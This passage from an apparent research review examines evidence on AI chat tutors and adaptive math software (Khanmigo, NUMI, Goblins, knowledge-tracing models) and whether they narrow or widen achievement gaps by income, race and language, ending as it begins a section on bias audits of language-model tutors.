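Students assigned to Khanmigo got new practice software and a chatbot together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Doing so would require comparing the same software with and without the chatbot.

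### Automatic help after a mistake

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues made that comparison in the same district in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026). Their platform, NUMI, has videos, practice problems and a chat tutor beside each problem. Nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools used it for one class period in March 2026, and about 6,300 of them took a four-question test a week later. These were ordinary math classes, so the students ranged from far behind to well ahead.

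NUMI randomly gave half the students the AI tutor. The others saw a worked solution when they got a problem wrong. Students with the tutor could click "Help me get started" before answering, then choose between a correct first step and a plausible wrong one. After a wrong answer, the tutor named the likely misunderstanding and led the student through the solution, asking a question at each step. This help appeared automatically, but students could skip it.

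The researchers also randomly assigned half of each group to a mastery rule that required students to get three problems in a row right before moving on. The rule was meant to give students a reason to use the tutor, because a student who gets one answer without understanding it is still stuck on the next problem.

| | Problems completed in first exercise | Got three in a row right | Score a week later on practiced topic (out of 2) |
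|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, free to move on | 5.2 | 30% | 0.78 |
| No AI, mastery rule | 9.8 | 58% | 0.74 |
| AI, free to move on | 4.2 | 28% | 0.74 |
| AI, mastery rule | 6.9 | 57% | 0.78 |

The mastery rule nearly doubled the share of students who got three in a row right, but on its own it didn't raise scores a week later. Some students may have reached three by luck, or by repeating a procedure they soon forgot. The AI tutor alone didn't raise scores either. Students with both the rule and the tutor scored slightly higher than students with only one, but no higher than students with neither.

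The researchers base their case for the tutor on a narrower result. Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2 percent of those with the tutor correctly answered the test question matching the first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it. They focus on this question because nearly everyone reached the first exercise, while the treatments changed who reached the next one. The difference just misses statistical significance, and it is one of several results they could have emphasized. This result is a reason to run a longer trial, but it is weak evidence that the tutor adds much.

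After a mistake, students under the mastery rule got their next attempt right about 40 percent of the time with NUMI's tutor and 32 percent without it. With the tutor, they also needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took about 8 minutes instead of 5. Some of the advantage came from the button that students could click before answering.

The extra time matters most for students who are behind, because they presumably make the most mistakes and so spend the most time on walkthroughs of solutions. After a first mistake, 57 percent of students with the tutor then got three in a row right, compared with 62 percent of students without it. A student who needs three walkthroughs in a 50-minute period may not reach the second exercise, while a classmate who needs none finishes both.

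NUMI's students also used their tutor more than Khanmigo's students did. The average student with the tutor and the mastery rule went through 2.3 walkthroughs in one class period, and 42 percent typed at least one substantive message about the math. Starting the help automatically therefore seems to solve much of the problem of students not asking for it. One class period is too short to show whether students would learn more over a year.

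### Goblins in Arizona

The chat tutor Goblins looks more effective, but the study behind it is weaker. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026, The Hechinger Report) describes the study. Deer Valley, a district near Phoenix, made Goblins available to 6,000 middle school students in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and the tutor helped through text, speech and drawings on a virtual whiteboard. The study's organizers encouraged teachers to use it with struggling students, but some teachers assigned it to whole classes and others ignored it.

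Students who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end math test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equates this with about three extra months of learning. But the study did not randomly assign students to use Goblins, and as Barshay points out, students who did more problems may have been more motivated to begin with.

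The difference is large enough to raise doubt that Goblins caused all of it. At four minutes a problem, 50 problems take a little over three hours. If Goblins caused the whole 0.11 SD, a student who did 50 problems gained about 0.03 SD an hour, roughly seven times the rate for Khan Academy. If students above the threshold averaged 100 problems, the rate would still be more than three times as high. Selection bias is a more likely explanation for much of the difference, though a tutor that talks could be that much better. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial.

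Half of the students reached two problems a week, which takes perhaps 8 minutes. Only 6 percent met the usual standard of half an hour a week, about the same share as on Khan Academy, so the 5 percent problem remained.

The pattern of use is more encouraging for equity. Barshay reports that the tutor seems to have engaged some English learners and some students with disabilities, two groups that can be hard to reach. Jing Liu, the University of Maryland researcher who led the study, suspects this is because students could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and six other languages. Barshay adds that teachers' control over the assignments may have helped. Goblins describes Deer Valley as a suburban, middle-income district, so the study is a poor guide to results in high-poverty districts.

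### Tutors in Ghana and the UK

The largest gain from a chat tutor in schools comes from Ghana, where Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp, in 11 schools. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students who used it twice a week at school gained about 0.36 SD more than students who did not, several times the Tennessee effect.

The figures are hard to compare, partly because the Rori result is expressed in standard deviations of score growth, which can make an improvement look bigger. If growth varied half as much as scores did, as in the Howard County data on DreamBox, the gain would be about 0.18 SD on the usual scale. The results also depend on what the comparison students received. Oreopoulos and Low note that practice software has had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. In Tennessee, the comparison students had a small group, an adult and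 usually software of their own.

Rori could still narrow the gap between children in poor and rich countries, since it runs on a messaging app instead of a laptop program and was tested in a country far poorer than the United States. But its average gain doesn't show whether the poorest or lowest-scoring students in those 11 schools kept up with their classmates.

The UK trial of Google's LearnLM involved 165 students at five secondary schools who were already using Eedi, an online math platform. When a student's answer to a multiple-choice question revealed a misunderstanding, the platform opened a text chat. Either a human tutor wrote the messages, or LearnLM drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. The students believed they were talking to a person in both cases. Oreopoulos and Low report that students who got LearnLM's drafts did at least as well as those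 with a human tutor alone.

The trial provides evidence for hybrid tutoring but little evidence about a chatbot working alone. The tutors could catch errors before students saw them, and the platform started the conversation, so students didn't have to ask for help. Students may also reply more readily to someone they believe is human. With 165 students, the trial was far too small to show whether those furthest behind gained as much as the rest.

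### Gains by income, race and language

Of these studies, the Khanmigo and NUMI trials give the most detail on who gained. The table shows each group's gain from the AI program, then the gain for all other students. Khanmigo's gains are in SD per term. NUMI's are in percentage points on the test question that matched the first exercise, among students under the mastery rule.

| Students | Khanmigo: group / others | NUMI: group / others |
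|---|---|---|
| Eligible for subsidized meals (NUMI: free meals only) | 0.042 / 0.037 | 4.1 / 2.4 |
| Economically disadvantaged | not reported | 0.8 / 4.4 |
| Black | 0.035 / 0.043 | 2.3 / 3.4 |
| Hispanic | 0.036 / 0.040 | 7.1 / 1.9 |
| English learners | not reported | 6.3 / 2.5 |
| With a disability | 0.040 / 0.038 | 0.4 / 3.8 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Khanmigo's are small, but the trial could rule out only differences larger than about 0.05 SD a term, which is more than the average gain. Students eligible for subsidized meals could have gained about twice as much as the table shows, or almost nothing. Every student in the comparison was behind in math, so it measures the income gap among struggling students but not the gap between them and other students.

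The NUMI figures vary more. At face value, the tutor narrowed the gap between Hispanic students and others on this question from about 6 points to 1, and English learners gained more than twice as much as their classmates. But the comparison included only 441 English learners, and the margin of error on their advantage is about 10 points in either direction. Gelman's calculations suggest that a striking result for a small subgroup will usually shrink when someone repeats the trial.

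The two income measures gave opposite results, which shows how unreliable these comparisons are. Students who qualified for free meals gained more than other students, but students whom the district classed as economically disadvantaged gained less. The two groups are not identical, since 1,373 students qualified for free meals and only 859 were classed as disadvantaged. A researcher who reported only one measure could have claimed that NUMI narrows the income gap, or that it widens it.

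Estimated gains were larger for students with higher prior achievement, but again the differences were not statistically significant. In NUMI, the tutor added 3 percentage points for students above the median in math and half a point for those at or below it. In Tennessee, a student who started 1 SD higher gained an estimated 0.013 SD more per term, with a margin of error about six times that size.

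Barshay reports no test scores by income, race or language for the Goblins study, only that English learners and students with disabilities used the tutor more than expected. For Rori and LearnLM, Oreopoulos and Low give only overall results.

### Letting the tool do the thinking

Most students in Tennessee used their tutor too little. Students with a general-purpose chatbot can instead use it for everything, which researchers call over-reliance. They finish the work with correct answers but don't practice finding them.

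In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned high school math students to practice with no AI, with unrestricted GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 that guided them like a tutor. During practice, both AI groups did better than the group without AI. On a later exam taken without help, students who had practiced with unrestricted GPT-4 scored lower than the group without AI, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well as the group without AI.

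This is probably because students learn a method partly by having to recall and try it. If a chatbot supplies the method each time, the student skips that step and may not notice, because the finished homework looks the same. A teacher who sees only the homework won't notice either. Practice grades are therefore a bad way to judge a chat tutor, and a trial needs a later test that students take unaided.

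The restricted version prevented the harm but produced no clear gain. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized it would not give them answers. That explanation would fit the Khanmigo records. One Tennessee student, in the researchers' paraphrase, told Khanmigo to give the answer because there was no point redoing a problem already marked wrong.

AI assistants can also do harm outside math practice. Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 University of Maryland professors to add an AI assistant to their fall 2025 courses, which ranged from English to biology. Barshay reports that the assistant lowered students' engagement and grades. College students choose when and how to study far more than seventh graders do, so the result may not carry over to a supervised classroom.

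If over-reliance on chatbots harms learning, it could widen the achievement gap even if weak and strong students use them the same way. Suppose two students each have ten problems and ask a chatbot for the answer whenever they get stuck. If the stronger student gets stuck on two and the weaker student on six, the weaker student works out only four problems to the other's eight, which is half as much practice. Weaker students may also be more tempted to ask early, because each problem takes them longer.

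However, the weaker student may not lose much on those six problems. Without the chatbot, they might have guessed, copied from a friend or left them blank, and a clear explanation could be better than any of these. The loss also depends on whether the student reads the whole explanation or only the last line.

Experts at a 2024 seminar on mastery learning, cited by Oreopoulos and colleagues, thought struggling students were the most likely to use AI as a crutch. The trials neither confirm nor refute this. In Tennessee, where every student was behind, only about an eighth of the messages to Khanmigo were requests for the answer, yes-or-no replies or signs of giving up. But students who wanted answers may have stopped asking because Khanmigo withheld them, and the records included no stronger students for comparison.

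NUMI checked for over-reliance more directly, because it tested weaker students later without help. Under the mastery rule, students at or below the median in math answered the practiced question correctly 26.7 percent of the time if they had used the tutor and 26.3 percent if they had not. If the tutor had been doing their thinking for them, their score should have been lower. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so some harm remains possible, and the result applies only to a tutor that withholds answers. Students can also over-rely on help that doesn't come from AI. NUMI students without the tutor saw a worked solution after every mistake, which they could read as carelessly as a chatbot's reply.

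Experience with chatbots might matter as much as skill in math. In *Beyond Average Gains*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied university programming students in China who were learning three topics about graphs, the networks of points and links used in computer science. They randomly assigned students to either an ordinary text chatbot or a structured version that divided the lesson into stages and animated each step. Both versions ran on the same language model. In 282 usable questionnaires, students rated the structured version about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale for both ease of use and effectiveness.

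Students who rarely used chatbots rated the ordinary chatbot more than a point lower on adoption than students who used chatbots regularly. Li and colleagues report no such difference for the structured version, which suggests that setting out the steps may help people who don't know what to ask. But they did not test whether the pattern differed between the two versions, and they measured opinions, not learning or reliance. They also did not compare students by ability, income or race, so the study can't show whether weaker students let a chatbot think for them.

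Inexperience with chatbots may not be the main problem for low-income students. In Pew's 2025 survey, teenagers from the lowest-income households were more likely than those from the highest-income ones to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. If the poorer teenagers mostly use unrestricted chatbots, and these do as much harm as in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, using them at home could widen the achievement gap between income groups, whichever tutor the school buys. Pew did not ask whether these teenagers were getting answers or explanations.

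## How adaptive software can misjudge a student

Adaptive software can hold students back even when they use it as intended, because it can be wrong about what they know. It can move a student on before they have learned a skill, or keep them practicing one they have already mastered. Simulations show that these errors can fall more heavily on slower learners. Audits with real students have found that some models are less accurate for low-income students, with almost no difference by race. But these audits checked the software's predictions, not its decisions about when a student can stop practicing.

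### Estimating what a student knows

The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994. MATHia, a math program from the company Carnegie Learning, still uses it. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it needs four numbers for each skill:

- **initial knowledge**, the probability that the student knows the skill before practicing
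- **learning rate**, the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it from one problem
- **slip**, the probability that a student who knows the skill gets a problem wrong
- **guess**, the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill gets a problem right

After each answer, the program updates K, its estimate of the probability that the student knows the skill. The formula depends on whether the answer was right or wrong:

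**after a right answer: K′ = K × (1 − slip) / [K × (1 − slip) + (1 − K) × guess]**

**after a wrong answer: K′ = K × slip / [K × slip + (1 − K) × (1 − guess)]**

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill from the problem:

**new K = K′ + (1 − K′) × learning rate**

When K reaches 0.95, the program usually declares the skill mastered and moves the student on.

Suppose a student is practicing adding fractions, and the model uses an initial knowledge of 0.3, a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. The company has fitted the model to students who learn quickly, so the learning rate is 0.2. The student gets the first problem right, which raises K from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.659. The learning rate then adds a fifth of the remaining 0.341, which brings K to 0.727. The student gets the next problem wrong and the two after that right.

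| Answer | K with a learning rate of 0.20 | K with a learning rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Right | 0.727 | 0.676 |
| Wrong | 0.400 | 0.246 |
| Right | 0.800 | 0.615 |
| Right | 0.958 | 0.884 |

The program moves the student on when it estimates a 0.958 probability that the student has learned the skill. But if this student is a slow learner whose true learning rate is 0.05, the same four answers justify an estimate of only 0.884. Of 1,000 slow learners who gave these answers, about 116 would not have learned the skill, nearly three times the 42 that the program's estimate implies. One more problem would have helped a great deal, because a right answer would have raised the slow learner's estimate to 0.973 and a wrong one would have cut it to 0.514.

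A wrong starting estimate does less damage here. If the student learns at the assumed rate of 0.2 but began with initial knowledge of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the correct figure after four answers is 0.925. If struggling students differ from their classmates mainly in initial knowledge, as the chemistry students described earlier did, the danger is smaller than in the example.

### Moving slower learners on too soon

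Corbett and Anderson warned in 1994 that their own model overestimated below-average students, who got more practice than others but still less than they needed. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, used simulated students to measure how large the resulting gap could be. Slow learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and fast learners 0.3. None of the simulated students knew the skill at the start, and the slip and guess probabilities were both 0.2.

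Doroudi and Brunskill fitted one model to an even mix of slow and fast learners, which gave a learning rate of about 0.10. Then 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners practiced until the program classified the skill as mastered. They also tried a simpler rule, which Khan Academy and ASSISTments have used, that stops practice after a set number of correct answers in a row.

| Rule for stopping practice | Slow learners who hadn't learned the skill | Fast learners who hadn't learned the skill | Unneeded problems per student (slow / fast) |
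|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| Separate model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

The gap of about 5 points under the single model is small compared with the gap when all students do the same amount of practice. To get the gap that low with a fixed number of problems, a school would have to assign students about 46 unneeded problems each, meaning problems they do after they have already learned the skill.

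With a threshold of 0.95, about 5 percent of students are also expected to move on without the skill, so the slow learners did roughly as well as expected and the fast learners did much better. But small failures add up in math, where each topic builds on earlier ones. If a slow learner has a 5.5 percent chance of missing each of ten skills, and the chances are independent, about 43 percent of slow learners will miss at least one. The same calculation gives about 3 percent for fast learners.

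Doroudi and Brunskill found a larger problem when they changed how the simulated students learned. Real students may improve gradually instead of switching from not knowing a skill to knowing it. In the additive factor model, each problem adds a little to the student's chance of being right:

**chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability + learning rate × problems practiced))**

When students learned this way, the Bayesian model classified them as having mastered the skill far too early, when slow learners were getting 49 percent of problems right and fast learners 60 percent. Fitting a separate model to each group lowered these figures to 45 and 56 percent, leaving the 11-point gap unchanged. The fitted models had slip rates above 0.4, so they classified a student who got nearly half the problems wrong as knowing the skill but making careless mistakes.

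These simulations group students by how fast they learn, not by race or income. Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that the slow learners could represent students who have had less access to good teaching, but the simulations can't show whether low-income students learn more slowly from the same practice.

### Equal accuracy, unequal teaching

In *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) extended the simulation to courses with up to 20 skills. They also tested the mismatch from the worked case, in which a model fitted only to fast learners is used on slow ones. The figures below are for a 20-skill course and a threshold of 0.95.

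| Model that decides when to stop | Slow learners: skills learned | Slow learners: problems | Fast learners: skills learned | Fast learners: problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to slow learners | 98% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| Fitted to fast learners | 64% | 289 | 97% | 121 |
| Fitted to an even mix | 95% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |

Slow learners lost about a third of the course when the model was fitted to fast learners' answers, but only a few points when it was fitted to an even mix of students. A product developed mainly in high-scoring schools would therefore risk harming slow learners when sold to struggling schools, while one fitted to a broad range of students would mostly waste fast learners' time.

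Companies and researchers usually judge these models by how well they predict students' next answers. The standard measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A model may seem fair if its AUC is the same for every group.

Tschiatschek and colleagues built a case in which almost equally accurate predictions for two groups led to very unequal learning. One group learned slowly (a rate of 0.1) and often guessed correctly (0.4), while the other learned faster (0.3) and guessed correctly less often (0.2). A single model predicted both groups' answers with AUCs of 0.672 and 0.673. When that model decided how much students practiced, the slower group learned 29 percent of the skills and the faster group 75 percent. With a correct model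 for each group, both learned 96 percent, even though the AUCs were further apart, at 0.739 and 0.671.

The equal-AUC model assumed a learning rate of 0.65, so it stopped practice after about three problems per skill. The slower group needed about 15 and the faster group about 5. AUC did not reveal the mistake because it depends only on the order of the predictions, and a model can greatly overestimate every student's chances and still rank them correctly.

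Newer programs may use neural networks, which learn patterns from millions of past answers without assuming that students have a fixed learning rate. One did even worse in the simulation. It predicted the answers of slow and fast learners about equally well (AUCs of 0.676 and 0.655), but it kept choosing the same skill, and students learned 10 percent of the course or less.

### Audits with real students

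*Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) tested Bayesian knowledge tracing on the answers of 5,856 MATHia users in one northeastern US district. The model predicted answers about equally well for Black (AUC 0.783), Hispanic (0.785) and white (0.780) students, and for economically disadvantaged students (0.783) and others (0.779). It predicted English learners' answers slightly better than other students' (0.790 and 0.780). Results also differed little for combinations of categories, such as Black English learners.

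This is good evidence that the method can predict answers about equally well across races and incomes. However, Zambrano and colleagues tested only predictions, and the simulation by Tschiatschek and colleagues shows that teaching can be very unequal even when AUCs are equal. About 60 percent of the students were Black and over 70 percent were disadvantaged, so a model fitted to this district would suit them. The results don't show how well a model would suit the same students if they were a small minority in the data. Carnegie Learning has also spent two decades revising its problems to fit the method better, and newer products have not had time to do the same.

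Four neural models showed a small but consistent income bias in a larger audit. For *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained the models on 15.9 million math answers from about 119,000 students on Eedi, the UK platform. All four predicted answers less well for students eligible for free school meals or related school funding than for other students, by 1.8 to 2.3 points of AUC. Differences by gender were negligible, and the audit did not cover race or home language.

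The most accurate model, AKT, also had the largest income gap. Unlike the others, it estimates the difficulty of each question. Removing that feature cut its AUC from 0.807 to 0.766 and reduced its bias to the level of the other models. With that feature, AKT was about 4 points more accurate overall than the other models and its income gap was only half a point wider, so it probably still predicted low-income students' answers better than the others did. A company that chose AKT would probably improve its predictions for everyone but widen the difference between groups.

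Averages also hid variation between topics. Bias in the worst skill was more than five times the overall figure. Dang and colleagues found significant bias in 39 of 195 skills, a count they treat as an upper limit. They don't claim that students were harmed, because they did not test what a tutor would do with the predictions. The income of 71 percent of the students was also unknown, so the audit could have missed bias that affects them.

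Researchers disagree about how much this matters for current products. Dang and colleagues write that neural models have replaced the Bayesian method in practice, but Zambrano and colleagues call the Bayesian method the most widely used in tutoring systems. Software companies could settle the disagreement by saying which model each product uses.

### Kept below grade level

Software can also underestimate a student. Corbett and Anderson also warned that above-average students got more remedial exercises than they needed. In the 20-skill simulation, a model fitted to an even mix of fast and slow learners gave fast learners 170 problems when about 121 would have been enough. A fast learner can fall behind, for instance after missing months of school, and every unneeded problem delays that student's return to grade-level math.

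Struggling students seem to gain most from practice at grade level, though easier practice also helps them. *Learning Gains from Online Math Practice at Varying Difficulty Levels*, a study presented in April 2026, found this pattern in data from more than 37,000 students in kindergarten to grade 8 who used IXL in ten states. Higher achievers gained most from above-grade practice, and below-grade practice did not help them.

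The study compared students by the material they had practiced, so it has the same selection problem as other usage studies. A low scorer who gets through grade-level problems may have a better teacher or already be catching up. The study is still evidence against software that keeps low scorers on earlier material until they have mastered all of it. Some review helps them, but if the IXL results are right, a struggling seventh grader gains less from time on fifth-grade work than from time on seventh-grade work.

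Teachers can make the same mistake with software that lets them choose the lessons. A 2021 analysis by TNTP, a nonprofit that advises school systems, compared teachers on Zearn who started with the current grade's lessons, adding help when needed, with teachers who first went back over earlier grades. According to Zearn, students who started with the current grade completed 27 percent more grade-level lessons than students who had the same starting level but got the earlier material first. Among students of color and low-income students, the difference was 49 percent.

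Much of that is a matter of time, as Education Week (2021) pointed out, since a class that spends more time on third-grade lessons has less time for fourth-grade ones. It is more telling that classes that went straight to grade-level work had half as many problems that students kept getting wrong after several tries. The difference was larger in high-poverty schools and schools where most students were students of color. But teachers had chosen the approach, and they may have sent the classes that were already finding math hardest back to earlier material.

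Education Week reports that students of color and low-income students were more likely to get work from earlier grades, even when they were at the same academic level as their white peers. TNTP found this even among students who had already succeeded with grade-level work. In these classes, students from groups with lower average scores were more often wrongly kept below grade level.

### When a reading difficulty counts as a math error

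A word problem might read, "Ana has 12 stickers, which is 3 fewer than Ben has. How many does Ben have?" A student who can add but misunderstands "fewer than" may answer 9. The program records an addition error because addition is the only skill attached to the problem.

Suppose the student knows the skill, K is 0.90 and the other settings are the same as in the worked case, with a learning rate of 0.2. One wrong answer lowers K to 0.62. If the student misreads 40 percent of word problems and always gets those wrong, a model that accounted for the misreading would lower K only to 0.86, because the error is stronger evidence about the student's reading than about their addition.

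Rules that require several right answers in a row are even harder on such a student. A student who knows the skill and reads every problem correctly gets 90 percent right, and needs 3.7 problems on average to get three in a row. A student who can add equally well but misreads 40 percent of problems gets 54 percent right and needs 11.6, about three times as much practice before the program moves them on. This could partly explain the slower progress on Khan Academy in districts with many English learners.

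Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, looked for such misjudgments in two years of MATHia data from 8,549 students. They had no reading scores, so they used a model that predicts, from a student's first few interactions with the software, whether the student will pass the state English test. They labeled the quarter of each grade with the lowest predictions "emerging readers," a group that can include English learners, students with learning disabilities and others.

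In 2021–22, emerging readers got 69 percent of steps right on the first try without a hint, compared with 78 percent for other students. The program predicted 71 and 75 percent. It slightly overestimated the emerging readers and underestimated the others, the same pattern Corbett and Anderson found. Its errors were typically about the same size for both groups, so a check of overall accuracy would not have shown this.

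The gap varied greatly by skill. Predicted success for emerging readers was about 1 point lower in geometric transformations, 17 points lower in identifying units and 26 points lower in applying exponents. Stinar and colleagues call this bias against emerging readers, but the predictions may be accurate, since these students may get exponent problems wrong more often. The mistake would be to treat those wrong answers as proof that they don't understand exponents, when some of them may not understand the question.

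Stinar and colleagues suggest counting reading as a separate skill in the steps that depend on it. The program would estimate a student's reading as well as their math, and a wrong answer on a wordy problem could lower the reading estimate instead of the math one. They did not test this idea. It would work only if the software also gave students plainly worded problems in the same math skill, because otherwise it could not distinguish trouble with reading from trouble with math.

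### Fitting the model to the student

The simplest remedy is a stricter rule. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, requiring five right answers in a row instead of three cut the share of slow learners who hadn't learned the skill from 10.3 to 0.4 percent, but it doubled the unneeded practice. In the 20-skill course, the threshold in a model fitted to fast learners had to rise from 0.95 to 0.998 before slow learners learned 95 percent of the skills, and fast learners then did 175 problems instead of 121. Even a long streak doesn't always fix the problem. Khan Academy once required ten right answers in a row and found that students who took longer to get there were still more likely to miss the next problem than those who got the first ten right.

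Stricter mastery rules also leave less time for other topics. Stinar and colleagues cite research in which students learned significantly more when the software set a lower standard for mastery, because the benefit of reaching more topics outweighed the loss from learning each one less well. It is important to know whether this holds for struggling students, because a higher standard would keep them on each topic the longest.

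A company could instead use different settings for different groups. This worked in the simulations when students learned the way the model assumed. But those groups were slow and fast learners, and enrollment records don't show how fast a student learns. The company would have to group students by something the school does know, such as family income. Suppose it gave low-income students the slow learners' settings and better-off students the fast learners' settings. A fast learner from a low-income family would do 184 problems in the 20-skill course instead of 121. A slow learner from a better-off family would learn only 64 percent of the skills.

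Software can avoid sorting students into groups by estimating each student's learning rate. Tschiatschek and colleagues' model starts by giving the slow and fast rates equal weight. After each answer, it gives more weight to the rate that better explains the student's record. In the 20-skill course, both slow and fast learners mastered 97 percent of the skills, and each did about as many problems as with a model built for their rate. The model also worked fairly well for students with a learning rate of 0.18, which was not one of its options. They learned 94 percent of the skills, compared with 98 percent under a model with the correct rate.

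The software needs time to estimate how fast a student learns. With only one skill to teach, the model did little better than one fitted to all the students together, so a student would be most at risk of being misjudged in the first weeks. The method also assumes that a student learns every skill at the same rate, which was true of the simulated students in these tests but may not be true of real ones. Corbett and Anderson also adjusted their model to individual students, and lower performers still scored lower on the final tests, even though the model had rated nearly all of them as having mastered the material. Doroudi and Brunskill think this happened because the model's account of how students learn was wrong, which better estimates of the rate would not fix. In their simulations the additive factor model was more robust, but slow learners did 19 unneeded problems per skill.

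### Race and income in the model

Researchers disagree about whether models should use race or income. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, sets out the arguments about models that predict which students will drop out or fail. One argument for including such data is that if discrimination gives otherwise identical students different results, a model without the data will miss the difference. Another is that leaving race out can be a form of "colorblind" policy that keeps existing inequalities in place.

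Baker and colleagues reply that the gain in accuracy is uncertain, since demographic data improved predictions in some studies but made no difference or worsened them in others. Teachers can't act on a prediction based on a student's race as they can on one based on missed homework. Models trained on past results may also repeat past discrimination. They conclude that schools should use demographic data to check whether a model is fair, but not to make predictions. That argument is probably stronger for a tutor, which gets new evidence about the student with every answer and so has less need to guess from group membership.

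In *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues found that models usually predicted just as well without demographic data in four datasets on students at risk of failing. But leaving this data out doesn't remove group differences from the predictions, because other information, such as earlier grades, can carry the same differences.

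Some developers therefore try to remove every trace of group membership from a model. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) argues that doing this in a tutor can hurt the students it is meant to protect. If one group knows less math so far, a model forced to predict the same average for both groups will overestimate that group's knowledge. A tutor using it would offer those students less help, give them problems that are too hard and stop their practice too early.

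They also derive the smallest possible cost in accuracy of removing the gap, for a model that doesn't know which group each student is in:

**minimum added error = share of students in group A × share in group B × gap² / R²**

Evening out a model's average predictions for two groups of students adds to its error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. The added error depends on the gap between the groups' average predictions and on R², the share of the variation in group membership that the student's record explains. With two groups of equal size and a gap of 10 percentage points, the added error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.005 if R² is 0.5, and 0.025 if R² is 0.1. It is larger when the record is a weak predictor of a student's group, because the model then has to change many individual predictions to even out the averages.

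In one test with a neural model, removing the gap added 0.021 on average, an effect that is small but consistent in direction for each group. In a simulated tutor, the software's goal and the amount of help it could give mattered more than whether it had group information. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well as more elaborate methods. Dang and colleagues tried two other standard corrections, giving more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and result and training the model to hide students' income, but neither reduced the income bias.

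### Letting a teacher decide

A teacher who sees that a student is struggling with the wording can overrule the software, and Dang and colleagues recommend human review of mastery decisions for the skills and groups where an audit finds bias. One way to choose which decisions to review is to have the model make no prediction when it is unsure and leave the case to a person. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested this on Eedi data with models that withheld about 20 percent of predictions. The rate was close to 20 percent for students at every level of achievement, and between 19 and 22 percent for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. It was 15 to 18 percent in the younger years and 22 to 29 percent in the older ones, probably because the math gets harder.

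Even so, a class of 25 students doing 20 problems each would produce about 100 such cases in a session, so a teacher could realistically review only decisions to end practice on a skill. The method also catches only cases where the model's estimate is uncertain. In the worked case, the program moved the slow learner on with an estimate of 0.958, which would not have prompted a review.

Teachers know things the software doesn't, such as whether a student speaks Spanish at home or was ill last week. But they can also misjudge students. In the Zearn classes, teachers gave students of color and low-income students more work from earlier grades than they gave white students at the same level. A district that lets teachers overrule the software should check both the teachers' decisions and the software's for differences by race and income.

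## Whether chat tutors treat students differently by race, income or language

Language models change their replies when they have information about who the student is. In math tutoring, the measured differences are mostly small and don't consistently favor the same students. The evidence on race is the weakest, because the most detailed test of math tutors included no Black or Hispanic students. Most of the studies use simulated students, and none has shown that the differences lead anyone to learn less.

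### How an audit works

Practice software can misjudge a student by misreading right and wrong answers. A chat tutor also responds to the student's words, which may reveal something about their background. Researchers test whether this matters with audits, in which they give a model the same student work several times, change only the information about the student, and compare the replies. Comparing real students is harder because students from different backgrounds often also make different mistakes.

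Some audits use an explicit label, such as a prompt telling the tutor that a ninth grader comes from a low-income family. Others use an implicit cue, such as a name or a dialect. Labels allow a cleaner experiment, but they matter in practice only if a school or company gives the tutor that information, whereas students give implicit cues just by typing.

### A test of five tutors

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of tutoring so far. It tested five language models as tutors on 907 math questions and up to 500 questions each in physics and chemistry. The three small models were the general-purpose LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen trained further to teach. The other two were a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which answered only 272 of the math questions.

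Another language model played the student, a struggling and unmotivated ninth grader in math. The tutor's instructions included one fact about the student, drawn from nine options:

- **gender:** female or male
- **immigration:** native-born or immigrant
- **first language:** English or another language
- **family income:** low-income, middle-class or high-income

The student model did not receive this fact, so the fact could not directly change its behavior. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns. Another model then scored every tutor reply on five yes-or-no measures, and its scores agreed closely with those of three human annotators on a sample of 180 replies.

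Zhao and colleagues compared two descriptions of a student by taking the difference in the tutor's score on each question and ranking the differences by size. Their effect size, r, is the share of the summed ranks that favors one group minus the share that favors the other. It is 0 when the differences balance out and 1 when they all favor one group. Zhao and colleagues count 0.10 or more as meaningful. The table shows the average size of the effects in math across the four kinds of background, regardless of which group came out ahead.

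| What the tutor's reply does | Range of r across tutors | Tutors at 0.10 or above |
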